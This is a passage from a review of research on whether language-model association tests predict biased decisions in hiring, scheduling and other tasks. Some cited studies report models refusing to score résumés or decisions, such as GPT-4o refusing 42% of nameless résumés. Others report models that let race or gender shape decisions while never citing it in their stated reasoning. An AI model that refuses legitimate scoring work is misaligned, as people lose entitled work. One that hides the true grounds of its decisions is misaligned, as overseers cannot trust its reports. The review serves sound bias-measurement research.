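A model may also miss a cue. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, using names, pronouns and memberships to signal two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked four models to identify the group in 504 of these versions. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates as intended in at least 98.5% of answers, but Native American candidates in only 48% and white candidates in 8%, mostly because they answered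 that they could not tell. An audit could therefore find no gap for Native American candidates because the model missed the cue.

A model can recognise a person's group without using it in a decision. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports that models with speech input often failed to adapt to a speaker's group even when the task called for it. Their stereotyped behaviour followed the same pattern whether or not they were good at identifying speakers. An auditor who finds no decision gap should therefore ask the model a separate question to check that it can detect the cue, though a correct answer won't show that it detected the cue while making the decision.

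### The Chilean surname study

Abdullah X measured both associations and decisions in the same models, with surnames as the cue. It used 30 Chilean surnames: ten elite, ten common, and ten rare ones with no particular status. The rare surnames serve as a control because elite surnames are often unusual, so a model that scored any unfamiliar name higher could otherwise seem to recognise class.

Eight models answered 1,032 prompts each. The association questions were about the prestige of a person's university and the type of secondary school they attended. In the forced version, the model had to divide 100 points among outcomes ordered by status. The association score is the average number of points it gave to high-status outcomes. A second version let the model answer that a surname is not enough to tell.

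The points that Abdullah X calls "probability mass" are stated probabilities, and the study contains no token probabilities. Since a model's stated and token probabilities can differ even for a die roll, the results don't show whether a probe based on token probabilities would have predicted the decisions better.

Abdullah X tested decisions with 192 generated profiles for academic selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and a rubric determined the correct score. The models scored each profile with no name, with an elite surname and with a common surname. The table gives the differences in scores between elite and common surnames.

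| Model | Association gap (stated points) | Decision gap (score points) | Decision gap (standard deviations) | Equivalent to zero within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.052 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.536 | +0.031 | Yes |
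| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.146 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 | No |

Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-5.4 Nano, gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common surnames. All eight gave elite surnames more points than rare surnames, so rarity does not explain the associations. The size of the associations depends on the question. GPT-5.4 Mini's gap was 16.6 points for university prestige alone in an exploratory phase, and 40.8 points for the two topics combined in the main study.

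When the models could abstain, they differed widely in how often they did. Gemini guessed the status of every elite surname and no others. Claude guessed for every elite surname, 45% of the common ones and 70% of the rare ones. Mistral guessed for 75% of elite surnames. DeepSeek, Qwen and both GPT models always abstained, and Llama nearly always did.

#### How to show that a gap is small

The decision gaps in the table look tiny, but even a large gap can fail to reach statistical significance in a small or noisy study. Equivalence testing instead assumes that a meaningful gap exists unless the data rule it out. The researcher chooses the smallest gap that would matter, here 0.10 standard deviations of the scores. One test checks whether the data rule out a gap of +0.10 or more, and another checks whether they rule out a gap of −0.10 or less. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the gap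 counts as practically zero. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits.

Five models passed, though Qwen's 90% interval barely fits within the allowed range, and its 95% interval runs up to 1.93 score points, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The two GPT models failed because their intervals were too wide. GPT-5.4 Nano's runs from −6.90 to +4.44 points, so the study can't rule out a sizeable advantage for either group of surnames.

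Of the eight gaps, only Llama's small advantage for elite surnames was significant (p = 0.040). If no real gaps exist and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of eight tests is significant at the 5% level is about one in three.

A margin set in standard deviations also equals a different number of points for each model. The table implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for Llama and about 37 for GPT-5.4 Nano, so a margin of 0.10 standard deviations is 0.15 points for Llama and 3.7 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Llama and DeepSeek ranked the profiles fairly well but missed the rubric's correct scores by about 58 points on average, so they seem to have used a much narrower scale. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations can be large enough to matter, since it brings the impact ratio below 0.80 when an employer selects only the top 2%.

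#### What the correlation can and can't rule out

Across the eight models, the correlation between the association gap and the decision gap was 0.201 (p = 0.633). Abdullah X concludes that association did not reliably predict decisions, and notes that the estimate is imprecise. The usual formula for a confidence interval shows how imprecise. It transforms r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3):

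- transformed r = ½ log((1 + 0.201) / (1 − 0.201)) = 0.204
- standard error = 1/√5 = 0.447
- 95% interval = 0.204 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.67 to 1.08

Converted back to r, the interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with a probe that predicts decisions well and with one that ranks the models in largely the reverse order. The sign of the correlation also depends on how the gaps are scaled. The 0.201 uses raw score points, and the two GPT models, with their large and noisy gaps, dominate it. With the standardised gaps from the same table, the correlation is about −0.19.

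Abdullah X also paired each elite surname with a common one and compared the two measures for each of the ten pairs in each of the eight models, which gives 80 cells. The correlation across cells was 0.065 (p = 0.565). The same formula would put the upper limit near 0.28, but it assumes that the cells are independent, and every model uses the same ten pairs. If the surnames were spread evenly, each cell also has only about 19 profiles, and the noise from such small samples pulls the correlation towards zero.

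Testing more models would not necessarily have made the correlation more informative, because nearly all the decision gaps were close to zero and there was little for the association scores to predict. The results for individual models are stronger evidence than the correlation. Gemini gave elite surnames 62 more points than common ones but scored matched profiles almost identically, so a large association need not produce a decision gap.

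It is harder to say why the association did not enter the decision. Gemini stated the association even when it was free to abstain, guessing the status of every elite surname. It also followed the rubric almost perfectly, with scores an average of 1.4 points from the correct ones. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a surname adds no information once a rubric fixes the score. But the result would have been the same if the model had missed the surname among the evidence, or if it ignored surnames only when making decisions.

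Abdullah X also ran versions without the rubric's weights and versions with the name only in the file's metadata. Neither change produced a gap between elite and common surnames that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But both kept the same evidence, so the study did not test files with little evidence, where an association should matter most.

Comparing two surnames can also miss an effect that both names have. Relative to no name, an elite surname lowered Qwen's profile scores by 2.7 points, a common one by 3.3 and a rare one by 5.8. These were the only secondary results that remained statistically significant after correction. They suggest that the presence of a name affected the scores more than its status did.

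The profiles were synthetic. Abdullah X planned to check whether the results would hold in repeated runs, in English or with another provider of the DeepSeek model, but only if spending stayed below $6.75. It had reached $7.10, so Abdullah X did not do these checks. The findings therefore apply to a single run of one set of prompts.

### What realistic context brings out

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how models' interview decisions change when an employer's prompt describes the company, the job and how few people the company can interview. They gave models real résumés with different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

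With a simple prompt, four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points in interview rates. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap in one Mistral model rose from 2 points to 11. With the same context, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering removed these gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The largest gaps were about 12 points. Whenever adding context produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

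A shift in the cut-off could explain part of the increase. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with simple prompts and 40% with realistic ones, which would have put many more candidates near the cut-off. If the scores behind the answers followed bell curves, that shift would widen a 2-point gap to about 4 points, leaving the other 7 points unexplained.

The language about diversity in Meta's description does not explain the gaps, which stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed it. A stereotype about who is competent does not explain them either, because it would favour white men. An auditor who had measured such a stereotype with a forced-choice probe and used it to predict these decisions would have got the direction of the gaps wrong.

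Karvonen and Marks have better evidence that the models were responding to race and gender themselves. They found the directions in each open-weight model's internal activity that distinguish Black from white and male from female, and set every candidate to the midpoint. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumés gave no name and the only cue was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, which had led the models to favour those candidates. The models' written reasoning would not have revealed this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic details changed, but never gave race or gender as a reason.

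Later work on the same résumés found smaller gaps in the same direction. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model propose features that might affect decisions, then rewrote each résumé to add or remove them. In all seven models they tested, they found at least one significant gap favouring women or Black candidates where the model rarely cited gender or race as a reason. The gaps were between 2.7 and 5.1 points. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because the method reports only effects that pass a significance test and sometimes stops testing early when the evidence looks strong.

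Real job details do not always produce large gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) matched invented candidates to 6,007 real US job postings and asked 14 models for a one-word decision on whether to call each candidate. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose to call candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every newer model either showed no significant gap or favoured the Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The gender results followed the same pattern, with newer models favouring women by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4 Mini, released in March 2026, showed no detectable gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

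The advantage for women also appears outside the United States. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them in Japanese. Female names raised the score by 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Telling the models to disregard gender made little difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o then refused to score 42% of the résumés.

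Keita and colleagues instead asked five older models for a salary estimate, with each model playing two kinds of recruiter. In all ten combinations, the average estimate was higher for the male version of a résumé, by 0.98 to 2.82%. These résumés also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". In a separate test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male details still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

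The question may explain the change of direction. Men earn more than women on average, so a model that estimates what a candidate will be paid can reproduce this pattern from its training data and still answer the question. There is no rubric for the correct salary, and a résumé leaves much room for guessing.

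## Studies in which the probe did predict the decision

The Chilean study found large associations and almost no decision gaps, but other studies have found associations that do show up in a model's decisions. The best known is *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025). They noted that GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on existing benchmarks. It answered "not enough info" to 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, and on Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decisions, it said yes to women 90.3% of the time and to men 89.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected that these tests were too direct, and that a model trained not to express stereotypes might still follow them in tasks that don't mention prejudice.

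### A probe and a decision built to match

Their probe is the word list described earlier, in which a model writes "Julia" or "Ben" after each word. Half the words belong to one side of a stereotype, such as "wedding" and "family", and half to the other, such as "office" and "salary". This is a forced-choice probe, because the instructions offer only the two names. But it uses the model's written answers, so it also works on commercial models that hide their token probabilities. The score is

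bias = (family words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (career words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1

Suppose the list has seven family words and seven career words. The model gives Julia three family words and one career word, and gives Ben four family words and six career words. The score is 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1. Apsel and Jones, like the paper's own worked example, divide by the seven words of each kind instead, which gives 0.29.

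The decision test uses the same stereotypes. The model first writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple who are running two workshops. It then decides which of them should lead the workshop on weddings and which should lead the one on management. In a test of race and hiring, the model writes profiles of a Black and a white candidate and recommends one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. Bai and colleagues tried to choose decisions that would not sound discriminatory. For example, the model decides which of two preschoolers, one Black and one white, should draw the word "painful" and which should draw "joyful". The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 50% is neutral.

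The study covered eight models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Each model received four wordings per stereotype, 50 times each, for a total of 33,600 prompts. In the main set of runs, the association score averaged 0.24 and 65% of decisions followed the stereotype. The association and decision tests each found significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

The models refused about 20% of the decision tests and, according to the paper, none of the association tests. The second figure may be too low, because in the supplement Bai and colleagues leave eight of the 168 association scores in the main set blank and explain that blanks mean the model refused. Their averages count those blanks as 0, the score for an unbiased list. The difference in refusals is still large, and it suggests that safety training makes models refuse decisions about people more often than lists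 of words.

### How strong the link was

To measure the link between the tests, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both in a single prompt: first the word list, then the profiles, then the decision. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), used the same design and reports the same result. Psychologists usually correlate the two kinds of score across individual people, and here each prompt stands in for a person. With 617 prompts, the fitted equation was

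log-odds of a stereotyped decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × association score

A one-point rise in the association score multiplies the odds of a stereotyped decision by e^0.986, or 2.68 (95% interval about 2.1 to 3.4). The chance of a stereotyped decision is 61% with a balanced list and 81% with a perfectly stereotyped one.

The word lists also predicted decisions better than word embeddings did. Pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless predictor, was 0.097 for the lists and 0.015 for embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. Neither explained most of the variation in decisions. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4 at temperature 0, the coefficient rose from 0.986 to 2.21. Llama 3 8B gave a coefficient of 0.95, close to GPT-4's 0.986, but with only 133 usable responses its interval ran from 0.09 to 1.81.

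Bai and colleagues give several reasons why they found a link where earlier researchers had found little. Their two tests cover the same content, while earlier studies often compared measures of different things. The tests also make the model choose between two people, and psychologists have found that such choices bring out implicit bias more than judging one person at a time. Finally, word lists record what a model writes after safety training, which embeddings may miss. Bai and colleagues recommend the lists as a "first indicator" of a problem, since nobody can test every decision a model might make.

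All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Apsel and Jones found that some newer models had much lower word-list scores when they reasoned before answering.

### What a shared prompt can show

When GPT-4 answers the workshop question, the prompt already contains its own list, which may include "management – Ben". That list could itself make a stereotyped decision more likely. The regression can't separate this effect from that of an association that influences both answers. Replacing the list with one from another run would help separate the two.

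The design also limits what the correlation means. All 617 prompts used GPT-4, so the scores vary with the stereotype, the words drawn and chance. The result shows that a more stereotyped list tends to come with a more stereotyped decision in the same reply, but an auditor usually needs to know whether a high probe score predicts biased decisions in a separate test.

Bai and colleagues also ran the two tests separately, and their supplement gives the results. For GPT-4, they often disagree:

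| Stereotype | Association score | Decisions that follow the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skin and negative words | 0.998 | 46% |
| "Black" and words for guilt | 0.955 | 55% |
| Women with family, men with careers | 0.762 | 86% |
| Black names and negative words | −0.003 | 84% |
| Asian names and negative words | −0.242 | 80% |

Each decision figure comes from at most 50 answers, so it could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points. That error is too small to explain the gap between GPT-4's word pairings and its decisions. GPT-4 paired dark skin with negative words almost every time, but its related decisions were at about chance. With Black names, its decisions showed more bias than its word pairings.

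Averaged over the eight models, the association and decision scores for the 21 stereotypes have a correlation of about −0.10. Much of the reason it is so low is the four tests that use ethnic names, which have association scores close to zero even though between 72% and 78% of their decisions follow the stereotype. Without these tests, the correlation is about 0.32, which could still be chance with only 17 stereotypes.

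A mismatch in content between the two tests may explain the results for names. The association test pairs names with words such as "love" and "awful", while the decision test assigns candidates to higher- and lower-status jobs. A model could associate Black names with secretarial work without associating them with unpleasant words. If so, even a probe that seems closely matched to the decision can measure the wrong association.

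The association scores for names were also unstable. GPT-4 scored 0.89 for Hispanic names in a pilot a few months earlier, but −0.002 in the main set. The share of stereotyped decisions hardly changed, from 73% to 72%.

The separate tests provide little evidence about which models are more biased. Llama 2 7B had the lowest average association score (0.03) but the second-highest share of stereotyped decisions (67%). Across the eight models, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to 0.84, which is as inconclusive as the Chilean study's correlation. Because of refusals, the models' decision averages also don't all cover the same stereotypes.

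### Choosing between two people or judging one

Bai and colleagues tested one of their explanations by changing the decision from a comparison to a yes-or-no question. GPT-4 still filled in the word list first, but then wrote a profile of only one person and answered whether that person should lead a particular workshop.

In the comparison, 86% of GPT-4's decisions about careers followed the stereotype. In the yes-or-no version, it scored 1.00 for Ben leading the career workshop and 0.94 for Julia, where 1 means it always said yes. The difference was larger for the home workshop, with 1.00 for Julia and 0.69 for Ben. The stereotype still had some effect, but it lowered Julia's score for the career workshop only slightly. The result suggests that a stereotyped list in the prompt is not enough to produce a heavily stereotyped decision.

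In a comparison, if the model leans even slightly towards Ben for management, he gets the management workshop and Julia gets the other one. A yes-or-no question lets the model approve both. Bai and colleagues suggest that training may add to this difference, because people usually rate a model's answers by picking the better of two.

The decisions in Tamkin and colleagues' test are also yes-or-no questions about one person. GPT-4 slightly favoured women over men and Black people over white people in that test, whereas its word-association scores for race would have predicted the opposite racial preference. The same scores can therefore predict a model's decisions on one test but not on another.

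Asking a model to compare people doesn't always produce bias. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested could declare a tie, and did so whenever two applications were otherwise identical. Bai and colleagues' prompts don't allow a tie, so the model has to treat the two people differently.

In a 2024 blog post, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman thought the preprint's study was well done but its result unsurprising. She argued that fine-tuning changes how a model responds to certain kinds of prompt but has little effect on its responses to others. Because there is no agreed way to sample prompts, she wrote, it is "not too hard" to find some that give a large effect. She proposed giving more weight to tasks likely to occur in practice, such as ranking résumés.

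By that standard, the executive and secretary test is more informative than the one about preschoolers' drawings, but it still leaves out most of the information a recruiter would have. Bai and colleagues warn that decisions so similar to the association test may not represent real use.

### When the model writes the evidence

In Bai and colleagues' test, the model's only information about the candidates comes from profiles it has just written, whereas an employer's software would normally read a résumé that someone else wrote. The researchers report in their preprint that such profiles often contain stereotypes, such as praise for women's warmth and men's competence. A model that describes Julia as caring and Ben as decisive can then cite those descriptions when it assigns the workshops.

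In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had six models write personas of a given gender, race or political ideology, then act as those people in four situations, such as deciding whether to leave home after a flood warning. They measured the gap between groups as the highest group's rate of choosing an action minus the lowest group's. For GPT-4o, this gap averaged 0.55. When a community safety group advised the personas not to join a protest, 99 of the 100 Asian personas complied, but none of the Black or Native American personas did.

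The researchers also asked the models directly to guess a person's group from a choice that person had made, with "unknown" as an option. GPT-4o's average gap on these questions was only 0.08, nearly all of it from one case in which the model always answered "politically liberal". Direct questions would therefore have badly underestimated the differences between the personas.

Li and colleagues then removed the written personas and left only a name and a group label. In the flood scenario, GPT-4o's gender and racial gaps disappeared, as they did when the model wrote personas without knowing the situation. The gaps came back when the researchers told it to describe how likely the person was to evacuate. In this scenario, the instructions for writing the persona already covered much of the decision.

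This study is often relevant to arguments about hidden bias, but it offers limited support for using a forced-choice probe to predict decisions. It compares actions with answers to a direct question that allows abstention, not with a word-association test. The personas also decide for themselves, so the model isn't selecting, scoring or rejecting anyone. Some of the gaps match differences between real people, such as women evacuating more often than men, although Li and colleagues describe the models' gaps as exaggerated.

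### Appointments for transgender patients

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) used Bai and colleagues' word test and then a decision with more obvious consequences. In the word test, seven models labeled positive and negative words as "transgender" or "cisgender" (having a gender that matches one's sex assigned at birth). The words covered eight topics, including appearance, honesty and crime. In both English and Spanish, the models mostly labeled the negative words "transgender".

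The models then acted as schedulers with one medical appointment and two patients, one transgender and one cisgender. Hirsch and colleagues presented 100 pairs for each of eight services and showed every pair in both orders. When asked directly, all the models had agreed that the two patients should be treated equally.

The OpenAI and Gemini models gave transgender patients more of the appointments for HIV tests, tests for other sexually transmitted infections and mental health care. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, breast care and prostate examinations. A general score for negative words can't predict these differences between services, because if negative associations simply led to worse treatment, transgender patients would get fewer appointments for all of them.

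A more specific probe might have predicted the decisions. A model that associates transgender people with HIV could plausibly give them more HIV tests, and one that associates gynaecology with cisgender women could pass over transgender men who need it. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the models treat how common a group is among patients as a sign of how urgently an individual needs care. They don't report a correlation between the two tests, so their study shows bias in both but doesn't show that one predicts the other.

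They also repeated the decisions with symptoms added to the records so that both patients had equally urgent needs. The gaps shrank but did not disappear. Similarly, labels mattered less in school counselling once the models had grades and attendance figures. Asking the models to explain their choices narrowed the gaps in gynaecology and prostate care but not in sexual health, and in mental health it increased the preference for transgender patients.

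### Token probabilities as predictors

The word lists and appointments use written answers. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, tested whether token probabilities can predict what a model writes. RPAM stands for Relative Probability Association Metric. The researchers give a model an unfinished sentence such as "These words are associated: man and" and read its raw score z for each word on a fixed list, such as "math", "algebra", "poetry" and "art". They convert the scores into shares with the softmax function:

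p(word i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over the words on the list. For single-token words, this is the rescaling described earlier, with many options instead of two. Hodel and colleagues think their measure works better than earlier ones because it compares words with each other in this way.

One study measured how pleasant a model finds a word by subtracting its average share for unpleasant words, such as "poison", from its average share for pleasant ones, such as "sunrise". The study did this for 399 words with Mistral-7B-Instruct, then asked the model to rate each word's pleasantness from one to five. The model gave a usable rating for 398. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.73, where 1 would mean both ranked the words in the same order.

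This is strong evidence that token probabilities can predict a written answer to nearly the same question. But on this task, human ratings of the words from a 1986 list predicted the model's answers even better, with a correlation of 0.89.

The other tests of written or classified answers used film reviews. Hodel and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well RPAM matched a model's judgement that a review was positive or negative. An F1 score of 1 means perfect agreement, and guessing scores about 0.5. The score was 0.74 for Mistral and 0.92 for a version of GPT-2 that its developer had already trained on the same collection of reviews.

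Most of the words and reviews had nothing to do with social groups. RPAM reproduced ten associations found in people, several of them about race, gender or age, but the researchers did not compare these with the models' decisions. The 0.73 therefore can't show whether a probe of racial associations would predict who gets a job.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature*) is the best-known study of dialect and comes closer to that question. The researchers gave models short texts in African American English or Standardised American English and compared the models' predictions about the speaker. The models linked African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and more often chose conviction and the death penalty for its speakers in hypothetical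 criminal cases.

The employment and court results also come from the probabilities of possible continuations, such as a job title or a verdict, so Hodel and colleagues list the study among measures based on continuation probabilities. The study shows the same prejudice in associations and hypothetical decisions, using prompts that give almost no information about a person except how they speak. It does not test whether the prejudice would persist in a written decision based on a résumé or trial evidence.

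### Why safety training might miss both tests

The study of Llama 3 by Sun and colleagues, described in the previous section, offers a possible mechanism. They argued that the trained model's safeguards miss a word list because the model interprets "black" and "white" as colours. Bai and colleagues deliberately made their decisions sound harmless. If the safeguards react to recognisable prejudice, they could miss such decisions for much the same reason, and would be more likely to react to a question that names a person's race and asks about a loan.

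Sun and colleagues tested their explanation by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms. Stereotyped pairings in the word test fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. When they trained only the earlier layers, biased answers to BBQ questions about race also fell, from 46.5% to 26.4%. Training aimed at the word test therefore also reduced bias on BBQ, which is better evidence of a common cause than a correlation between scores.

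This evidence still doesn't cover decisions about people, because in BBQ the model chooses which of two people fits a description. Fine-tuning on sentences about racial inequality could also have made the model more careful about race in general. And the explanation doesn't fit all of Bai and colleagues' results. Names such as DeShawn made Sun and colleagues' model less biased in the word test, presumably because it recognised them as signals of race. Bai and colleagues also found little bias when they used ethnic names in word lists, but their models still gave people with those names the lower-status jobs.

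### The dispute over the human test

Psychologists have argued for years about whether the Implicit Association Test predicts what people do. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between test scores and measures of behaviour and judgement. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, found a correlation of only about 0.15 for race. They concluded that the test was no better at predicting discrimination than asking people about their attitudes.

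In a larger analysis, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019) found that results varied widely between studies. They argued that researchers should ask when the test predicts behaviour instead of whether it does, and Bai and colleagues quote this passage in their preprint. The correlation rose to about 0.37 in the small group of studies that combined several favourable features, including behaviour that involved comparing two groups and a close match between the test and the behaviour. Bai and colleagues built both of these features into their decisions.

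Even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in behaviour, too little to predict how a particular person will act. Another meta-analysis, by Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), found that changing people's scores on implicit tests did not correspondingly change their behaviour. A developer who lowers a model's word-association score should therefore check its decisions separately.

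The human evidence is only a rough guide to language models. The human test measures how quickly people sort words, while a model writes out its associations. Bai and colleagues caution against comparing the two scores. Repeated runs of one model also differ from a sample of people, who each have their own history and attitudes.

### Which features go with a strong link

Whether the probe and the decision concern the same content seems to matter most. RPAM predicted pleasantness ratings well, without comparing people, because both measures concerned how pleasant a word is. Bai and colleagues' word lists about careers agreed with decisions about career workshops, but their lists of pleasant and unpleasant words did not predict who would get the executive job. Using the same format for the probe and the decision may strengthen the link further, though putting both tasks in one prompt also lets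 the first answer influence the second.

Effects also tend to be larger when the model must choose between people, as the comparison with Bai and colleagues' yes-or-no questions shows. Evidence about merit matters too. The models in Hirsch and colleagues' study relied less on patients' identities when also given symptoms, and many prompts in the positive studies gave the model little information beyond a name, a group label or its own description of a person.

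These features often occur together, so the studies can't show how much each contributes. A real hiring decision usually has only one of them, which is that candidates compete for a place. The recruiter's question isn't a copy of a word test, and the applicants supply their own evidence.

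## Whether different bias tests agree about the same models

An employer buying screening software may want to know which of several models is least biased. A bias test is useful for this only if it ranks the models correctly. One way to check is to run two tests on the same models and see whether the rankings agree. Abdullah X's eight models were too few to settle this, but researchers had been making such comparisons with older models since 2020.

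### Word vectors and the software built on them

Early work on bias in word vectors assumed that removing it would also remove bias from any software that used them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They measured bias in the vectors with WEAT, a test by Caliskan and colleagues that compares, for example, how close male and female words are to words about careers. They then used the vectors in software that detects hate speech or works out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference), and measured how much accuracy differed between groups. To get enough points for a correlation, they made the vectors more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors after training, and repeated both measurements each time.

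No correlation held across tasks, languages and types of vector. WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with gender gaps in coreference when the vectors came from the program word2vec, but none when they came from fastText. For hate speech in English, WEAT scores correlated positively with one kind of gap when the researchers had moved the vectors and negatively when they had changed the training text.

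Coreference was the task closest to WEAT in content, since both used words for careers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) matched the content more closely by computing WEAT with words from the tasks. Correlations with coreference became moderate to high, but those with hate speech stayed close to zero.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tested 19 language models, including BERT and GPT-2, rather than word vectors. They measured how much each model's scores varied between groups. StereoSet scores did not correlate significantly with stereotyping in the text the models wrote (−0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion). Correlations for the other measures ranged from −0.58 to 0.73.

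Some of the mismatch arose because one measure used pleasant and unpleasant words, while the task it was supposed to predict concerned toxic language. When Cao and colleagues replaced these with toxic and non-toxic words, the measure's correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of the models' writing rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The correlation for race stayed at 0.41. Some of the increase for gender could be due to chance, because 0.91 was the highest of 12 recomputed correlations and only 12 of the models were suited to the writing task.

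*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) compared several bias measures with gender gaps in software that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the gaps, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. But the comparison used only five models, and with five points a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant. Researchers often put a word into a supposedly neutral sentence before measuring its associations, and the paper's more troubling result is that the choice of sentence affects the scores. Across random sets of occupations, the bias scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, had a slightly negative correlation.

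### When debiasing carries over

Another approach is to reduce bias in one place and see whether it changes in the other. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained versions of RoBERTa on ordinary data and on data they had altered to reduce gender bias. They measured how easily a second, small model could recover gender from RoBERTa's internal representations. This measure separated the versions much better than a WEAT-style score did. In occupation prediction, it ranged from 1.70 for a version trained on biographies without names and gendered words to 8.52 for one trained on extra copies of under-represented examples. The WEAT-style score stayed between 0.22 and 0.29.

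The new measure also showed that some debiasing was superficial. Without debiasing, the gap in accuracy between women and men in each occupation correlated with the share of women in that occupation at 0.76. Training on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation cut this correlation to 0.32, but gender was still almost as easy to recover from the representations. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the final layer, the correlation rose back to 0.70.

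Their measure correlated strongly with bias in coreference and less strongly with bias in occupation prediction, but they had computed it on the same dataset as the task. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison using a different dataset for the internal measure, and the relationship disappeared (r² = 0.025).

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested whether debiasing lasts through further training by reducing a model's bias, then training it for a new task without more debiasing. The improvement carried over, according to the summary in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). *The Birth of Bias* (2022) also found that changing the bias in a small language model's input vectors changed its bias in later tasks.

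These results are compatible with weak correlations across models. Reducing an association might reduce bias in one model's decisions even if association scores can't rank different models by that bias, because other differences between the models could also affect their decisions.

### Standard tests and realistic writing

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared standard bias tests with writing tasks that people might give a chatbot. They tested only for bias linking gender and occupation, in three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

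One standard prompt was an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is". The researchers added up the probabilities that the next token would be a male word or a female word, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. In the writing tasks for accountants, for example, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an accountant who uses a chatbot, and a short passage about an accountant for English learners. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task for each of 40 occupations, and the researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

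They applied the same formulas to the probabilities and to the texts:

- distance from parity = average of |male share − female share|
- skew = average of (male share − female share)

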